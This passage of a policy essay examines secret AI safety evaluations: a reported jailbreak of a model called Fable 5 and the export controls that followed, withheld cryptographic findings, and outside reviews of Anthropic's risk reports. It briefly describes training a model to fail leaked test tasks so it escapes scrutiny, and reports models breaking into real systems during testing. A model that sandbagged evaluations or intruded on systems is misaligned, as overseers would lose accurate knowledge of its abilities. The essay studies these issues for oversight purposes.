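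The technique clearly got around a safeguard, but whether it made Fable dangerous depends on what attackers could already do without it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how to exploit one flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do this too.

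If Anthropic's tests are right, the report is weak evidence of a serious danger. Suppose an official starts by giving a 10 percent chance that Fable's safeguards have a serious hole, one that lets attackers use its most dangerous abilities. Suppose also that testers would get a result like Amazon's 95 percent of the time if there were a serious hole and 85 percent of the time if there were only a minor one. The likelihood ratio is 95/85, or about 1.12, so the official should raise the chance only to about 11 percent.

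Moussouris called the government's response far out of line with the contents of the report. Anthropic chose Moussouris as the reviewer, which is a reason for some caution, but Moussouris described the technique specifically enough for other readers of the report to correct any errors. About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, also signed an open letter against the controls. They argued mainly that other models could do similar work, which they could know from experience without reading Amazon's report. Their signatures are therefore useful evidence about other models, but they are not 100 separate reviews of the report.

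The same caution applies to the companies that contacted the government. The calls from the five others greatly strengthened Amazon's warning if those companies had found problems themselves, but added almost nothing if they had only heard about Amazon's report, just as Curveball's many reports all came from one source. Amazon's own position is hard to interpret. As a major investor in Anthropic, it had a financial reason not to raise a false alarm, but it has not explained publicly why it tested Fable.

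Sacks did not name the company and asked readers to trust it because of its record. In Admiralty Code terms, readers were given a high letter for the source's reliability but not the details needed to choose a number for the information's credibility. Some officials also seem to have judged the opposing argument by its source. According to Kahn, an unnamed person told Axios that the administration considered Moussouris a "radical Democrat." Her politics have no bearing on whether weaker models can find the same flaws.

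The government may have had other evidence. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*, a weak secondary source, reports that Semafor's unnamed sources said officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The basis for the suspicion was unclear. If the suspicion was correct, quick action would be more reasonable, but the technique would still be no more powerful than Anthropic's tests suggested.

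Moussouris had also said that nobody could meaningfully fix the jailbreak, and that trying to would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic later reported that its new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. It acknowledged that the classifier also interrupted harmless coding work more often, which is roughly the drawback Moussouris had predicted.

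According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong." If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, its view is hard to reconcile with the decision to suspend the model. But the assessment is unpublished, and the public knows of it only from the company it favors, so the public can't see what CAISI tested or what reservations it had.

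### Cryptographic weaknesses that two companies withheld

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that researchers testing their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers. They did not identify the vulnerable systems, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

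CNA reported that two days before the statement, administration officials and AI companies had repeated the government's view that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." The public can't treat these as two independent assessments, because the government learned of the weaknesses from the companies, and the companies consulted the government about what to disclose.

OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. The NSA also urged owners of national security systems to speed up, according to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*. Changing cryptography across a large organization is difficult and expensive, so this is better evidence that the organizations take the findings seriously than a statement would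 be, though it doesn't show how bad the weaknesses are.

Anthropic had been much more open about two earlier findings. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so Anthropic could publish them with little risk to anyone.

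*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, explains how outsiders can check such work. For HAWK, anyone with the code can run the attack on a weaker version of the scheme for a few hours and see whether it recovers keys. The AES attack is only a speedup, which is harder to confirm. Even if a computer has checked a proof of the speedup, experts still have to confirm that it proves the right claim.

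A secret attack like the one on HAWK could therefore become very convincing soon after its release. Companies that expect to publish eventually have a reason not to exaggerate, because others could then expose them. But the two companies have not said when they will release their methods, and until they do, the public has to rely on their word and the government's.

### Arguments for and against secret tests

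Secrecy is easy to justify for the cryptographic findings because attackers could use the method if it were published. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the secret framework, accepts that evaluators should withhold information that could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

Tests also become less useful when people know what is in them. Hickok acknowledged that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Developers could also take advantage of a leak, because although they usually want high scores, here a low score avoids extra scrutiny. Suppose a model can do 40 percent of the 200 tasks in a test, and the threshold for extra scrutiny is 35 percent. If 50 typical tasks leak, the developer could train the model to fail them, which would lower its score to 30 percent.

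Secrecy may have strategic value too. The Semafor columnist thought the process was mainly meant to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. Companies may also be more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they trust officials to protect its secrets, which matters because the system is voluntary.

These are good reasons to hide test questions and attacks, but much weaker reasons to hide the definition of a covered frontier model or the evaluators' qualifications. The Cato Institute argued that without such information, people can't tell whether evaluators are competent or whether a company won approval through political connections. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that the public can't judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks.

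A favorable result is much stronger evidence of safety when the evaluators are competent. Suppose that 10 percent of new models are dangerous, and that evaluators wrongly flag 5 percent of the safe ones. If they catch 90 percent of the dangerous models, a model that passes has about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. If they catch only 20 percent, the chance is almost 9 percent, only slightly below the original 10 percent. People who hear only that a model passed cannot tell which kind of evaluator tested it.

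*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests following the example of older export controls. For decades the government published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. Companies could work out whether the rules applied to them.

This is a good example of how to separate rules from tests, but AI has no measure as convenient as key length. Officials could publish a threshold for the amount of computing used to train a model, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so they would fall on the same side of it despite their very different safeguards. A description of the abilities that trigger a review would be less precise, but it would at least let developers and Congress debate whether the government had chosen the right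 ones.

The agencies involved can publish some of their thinking without revealing attack methods. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency released ten practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). The practices are advice for developers, though, and don't explain how the government decides which models to review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith."

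### Seen and unseen evidence in these decisions

The same evidence can be seen by one person and unseen by another, so different parts of the research on secrecy apply to them.

| Person making the judgment | Seen secret evidence | Unseen secret evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NSA director designating a model | Benchmark results | Details that staff leave out of their summary |
| Officials deciding on the export controls | Amazon's report, for those who read it | Amazon's report, for those who only heard about it |
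| Anthropic and Moussouris | Amazon's report | Any other evidence the government had |
| Public judging the controls | None | Amazon's report and the government's assessment |
| Public judging the cryptographic findings | None | The weaknesses and the methods used to find them |

The second row matters because Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the jailbreak with the White House by phone, according to Kahn. An official who heard only that Amazon had broken Fable's safeguards, without reading in the report that the researchers had used code with known flaws, might have imagined something much worse.

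The jet memo and NATO experiments, in which secrecy had a small effect, are the closest evidence for how officials weigh secret assessments. The public is more like the moviegoers and the players in the disclosure game, who were often not suspicious enough when someone withheld information. Citizens might assume that the government would not shut down a major product without strong evidence. Moussouris's account suggests that this assumption would have been mistaken in June, unless officials had more evidence than Amazon's report.

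### Whether the secrecy heuristic influenced officials

The experiments on the secrecy heuristic used foreign politicians, government memos and intelligence ratings, but not AI assessments. It is therefore only a hypothesis that the heuristic influenced the officials who suspended Fable 5, and several ordinary explanations fit their actions at least as well.

One is urgency, because Fable was already on general release and, if the jailbreak was serious, every day of delay gave attackers more time. Suspending the model could be worthwhile even if officials thought serious harm was unlikely. If they expected that harm to be 20 times as bad as a temporary suspension, any probability above 5 percent was enough.

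By the same calculation, the heuristic could have changed the decision only if officials were already close to suspending the model. Suppose the secrecy of Amazon's report affected them as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.14, the illustrative figure used earlier for the NATO analysts. It would then have changed the decision only if they would otherwise have put the probability between about 4.4 and 5 percent. They would still have left the model alone if their estimate had been lower, and would have suspended it anyway if it had been higher. A larger effect would widen this range.

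Legal authority is another explanation. Export controls let the Commerce Department act within a day without first publishing its evidence, so officials could use these controls whether or not secrecy made the evidence more convincing to them. They may also have trusted Amazon because it is a large supplier of computing to the government. The administration was also already in conflict with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted, according to Axios. Some officials may have been ready to believe the worst about the company's models.

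To separate these explanations, we would need to know whether the same officials would have reacted less strongly if Amazon had published its findings. Earlier jailbreaks of other companies' models aren't a fair comparison. An administration official told Axios that those models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos.

Researchers could test the heuristic itself more easily. They could give security professionals a report like Amazon's, telling some that it was confidential, some that it was public, and others nothing about its status. They could then ask participants to estimate how many of eight other models could produce the same exploit. Unlike the questions about the jet memos, this one has a correct answer. Anthropic found that all eight models could produce the exploit, and independent researchers could repeat that test before the experiment began.

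## Ways to check an assessment that cannot be published

An unpublished assessment can mislead people even if nobody lies. The evaluators may get the wrong answer, a summary of their work may leave out the awkward parts, or readers may give the result extra weight because it is secret. Most safeguards deal with only one or two of these errors.

### Outside reviewers with confidential access

A developer can show its evidence to a qualified outsider, who then tells the public whether it supports the developer's conclusion. This mainly catches misleading summaries, though a good reviewer will also find some of the evaluators' mistakes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports this way. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. For a review the following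 March, METR (2026) read five passages that were left out of the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company had not intended. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

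In this case, secret evidence lowered the reviewers' confidence, so it would have been wrong to assume that the hidden examples were better than the published ones. The conclusion the reviewers agreed with also may not hold for the next model, because it depends on limited capabilities.

Something similar happened in November with the part of the same risk report about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the public version, Anthropic said the speedup was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

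The public statement could therefore be accurate and still mislead readers. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

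Two cases from one company don't show that withheld evidence is usually bad news, but it might be, at least on this subject. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's work were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Evidence about what is speeding up AI research can be both alarming and useful to competitors, so a company that hides only its trade secrets may also hide some of the most alarming evidence.

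Review can also catch plain mistakes. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no." METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests.

Even preparing for a review can reveal what an assessment missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts, which found three cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems. While gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

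### Who controls what the reviewer publishes

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review. It made no redactions, and METR changed only minor points in response to its comments. A veto still affects which reviews readers see. If reviewers write 70 favorable reports and 30 critical ones, and companies block 20 of the critical ones, the favorable share rises from 70 percent of the reports written to 87.5 percent of those published. Readers should therefore discount praise that a company could have blocked, but a veto gives them no reason to discount criticism.

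Anthropic has since given up the veto for METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted content. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its approval to publish. They include SecureBio, which is reviewing the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

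Redactions can do much of the same harm as a veto. In the November work on research speed, which Anthropic and METR had begun before the new arrangement, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster and so increase the risks.

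The public then has to trust the reviewer instead of the company. Cotra (2026) argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who works at METR, thought outsiders should have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying, not that their judgment calls are right. Publishing evidence would also make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. The November assessment could not fully meet that standard.

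METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, but AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own reviewers. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, although METR's published criticisms suggest that this has not silenced it.

Confidential access could also impress readers more than it should. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, says that the November assessment led many people to expect faster progress, although they could not see some of its key findings. That may have been reasonable. The post also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup, so it is less likely that the reviewers simply found what they expected.

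### Reporting how much access evaluators had

A government or company that won't publish a test can at least say what the testers were able to do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) offers a vocabulary for this. It separates access to the model, information about it, and time, then combines the first two into three levels.

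| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers ("black-box") | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word ("grey-box") | Substantial | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | See all the internals and retrain the model ("white-box") | Comprehensive | Exceptional jumps, or when release depends on the result |

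More access mainly reduces false negatives, in which evaluators miss a dangerous ability. More time also reduces them. If a model does something dangerous in one attempt out of 1,000, evaluators who make 500 attempts have a 39 percent chance of seeing it. They need about 3,000 attempts to raise that to 95 percent. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The American process under Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days, or about 21 working days, which would just reach the longest period that Charnock and colleagues considered.

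Knowing the level of access helps readers interpret a favorable result. Finding no problems is weak evidence of safety after three days of sending prompts, and stronger evidence after a month with full access. The levels come from existing practice, earlier research and discussions with experts, so it is unclear how much more accurate an AL3 evaluation is than an AL1 one. Skilled evaluators may also learn more from prompts than unskilled evaluators learn from the model's internals.

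Deeper access also creates risks. Someone who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design, and an evaluator who works for several companies could pass one company's ideas to another. Charnock and colleagues thought developers could manage these risks by letting evaluators examine a model through a controlled connection, without giving them a copy.

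### Publishing the design and hiding the questions

Evaluators can also publish part of the test. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommended keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content is mainly the questions, answers and scoring rules. The design is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that its scores measure it.

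Keeping test questions hidden stops developers from training a model on them. Truong and colleagues cited a case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems and none of ten recent ones. If the two sets were equally hard, the chance that all ten successes would be on older problems was about 1 in 185,000. The model had probably seen the older problems in training.

Publishing a test's design, even if its questions stay secret, guards against a different error, that the test doesn't measure what its name suggests. The SAT, an American college admission test, works roughly this way. Its owner keeps current questions secret but publishes studies of how well scores predict college grades. NIST has long tested face recognition software on images that it keeps from the vendors, while publishing its procedures and results. These examples show that the arrangement is practical,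 but not that it makes people's trust more accurate.

US agencies could do the same for the classified tests of AI models by publishing the abilities they measure, the number of tasks, and evidence that models with higher scores succeed more often in realistic attacks, without revealing any task. Truong and colleagues would keep scoring thresholds private, which makes more sense for a ranking of models than for a government rule.

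This safeguard can fail if the questions leak. Evaluators who test a model on its developer's computers send the developer every question, and the developer could record them. The hidden questions may also match the published design poorly, and only someone with confidential access to them can check that.

### Giving the secret evidence an opponent

Courts sometimes have to weigh evidence that one side can't see. In Britain, a judge may hold a closed hearing without the person challenging the government or that person's own lawyers. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, reads the secret evidence and argues for the excluded person. The advocate can press the government to disclose more and challenge whatever stays secret. Parliament created the role for immigration cases in 1997 and extended closed hearings to ordinary civil cases in 2013.

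The advocate's job is to make sure a judge also hears the reasons to doubt a secret report. In 2006, an advocate acting in two deportation cases noticed that the government had given inconsistent secret evidence about a false passport. The discovery depended partly on luck, because an advocate who saw only one of the cases would not have found the inconsistency.

The main weakness is that advocates who have read the secret evidence generally can't discuss the case with the excluded person without the court's permission. Suppose a report places a man in Kabul on May 3, when he was in a London hospital. He could easily prove this, but the advocate can't tell him the date. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects, must learn enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively.

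A cleared advocate might have helped in the dispute over Fable 5, where Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence. The advocate could have asked whether officials had tried the same jailbreak on weaker models. But the advocate would have needed the skill and equipment to run such tests, which few lawyers have. The export controls also took effect within a day, so any hearing would have come afterwards.

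### Deciding without the secret evidence

A decision-maker can also refuse to use evidence that the other side can't see. In 2024, Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The government defended the law partly with classified filings that TikTok's lawyers could not read. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law and said it had relied only on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed the Court's decision not to consider the classified evidence.

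Excluding secret filings prevents judges from giving them too much weight, but may also deprive judges of useful information. Suppose the public record justifies a probability of 70 percent that a threat is real, and the secret evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3. A judge who uses both correctly would reach 87.5 percent. A judge who ignores the secret evidence stays at 70 percent, while one who treats its ratio as 10 reaches about 96 percent. In this example, ignoring the evidence causes the larger error. The better argument for excluding it is fairness, since the other side had no chance to show that it was wrong.

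Secrecy can also influence such a decision indirectly. The justices gave substantial respect to the government's judgment about national security, and a judge may respect that judgment partly because officials have access to secrets. The approach also needs a public record strong enough to decide the case, which many AI assessments lack.

### Habits for people who read secret reports

Officials who can read a secret report may still give it too much weight. One way to reduce this risk is for them to rate the report before seeing its classification. A colleague removes the markings, and the reader writes down a probability. The reader then sees the markings and decides whether to change the figure, giving a written reason for any change, such as evidence that the classification indicates a source the text leaves out.

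Forensic science offers some support for this. In a 2006 study by Itiel Dror and colleagues, five fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had matched years earlier, this time with a misleading story about the case. Four of them changed their conclusions. The study was tiny and did not involve secrecy, but it shows that experts can be swayed by information they would do better not to have. Hiding a document's classification may be harder than hiding a story, because the document's wording often gives it away and agencies keep secret documents on separate computer networks.

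Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires American intelligence analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources. A sentence such as "one informant without direct access reported this, and nobody has confirmed it" makes it harder to mistake "Top Secret" for "reliable." The NATO experiment suggests that such descriptions may not be enough, because classification still had a small effect on analysts who saw ratings of source quality and credibility. The effect might have been larger without the ratings, but the experiment had no group without them.

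Agencies can also score the accuracy of their past secret assessments. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. They found that the analysts were very good at distinguishing what would happen from what would not, and their main fault was too little confidence. A record like this can correct too little trust in secret assessments as well as too much.

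Scoring needs many cases. If evaluators give each of 100 claims an 80 percent probability and only 65 turn out to be true, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because random variation would typically be about 4 percentage points. With 20 claims it would be about 9 points, so a 15-point gap would be much weaker evidence of overconfidence. AI evaluators make few major judgments, and some of those may never be settled. They could build a record faster by forecasting smaller events, such as whether outside researchers will find a serious jailbreak within 90 days of a model's release.

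### Testing the safeguards

Nobody appears to have tested any of these safeguards against the secrecy heuristic. An experiment could do so with short reports that each claim an AI model can perform a particular task. The researchers would run the tasks first to learn which claims were true. They would label half of the true reports and half of the false ones "confidential" and the rest "public." They would tell participants that confidential and public reports were equally likely to be true, so any extra belief in the confidential ones would be a mistake.

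The researchers would randomly assign security professionals to five groups.

| Group | What participants do before giving a final probability |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | Read the report and its label |
| Hidden label | Give a first probability, then see the label |
| Source statement | Read the report, its label and a description of the evaluators' methods and record |
| Scoring | Judge practice reports and learn how accurate they were on each kind |
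| Opponent | Read the report, its label and a critic's objections |

The main measure would be the average probability each participant assigns to confidential reports minus the average they assign to public ones. A safeguard works if it moves this difference toward zero. The researchers should also calculate Brier scores, because a safeguard that made people doubt every report equally would remove the difference without improving their judgment.

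If the effect without a safeguard is 0.3 standard deviations, as in the NATO experiment, each group would need about 175 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a safeguard that removed the effect entirely, and about 700 to have the same chance of detecting one that halved it. Fewer people would be needed if each judged more reports, because that would reduce random variation.

The weight people give to outside review needs a separate test, because the public usually hears a verdict without seeing the evidence. Researchers could tell participants that 80 percent of an evaluator's secret verdicts are right, and that the figure rises to 90 percent when an outside reviewer with full access agrees. They could then ask how likely a verdict is to be right if the reviewer agreed with it. Participants who answered 97 percent instead of 90 would be giving the review too much credit.
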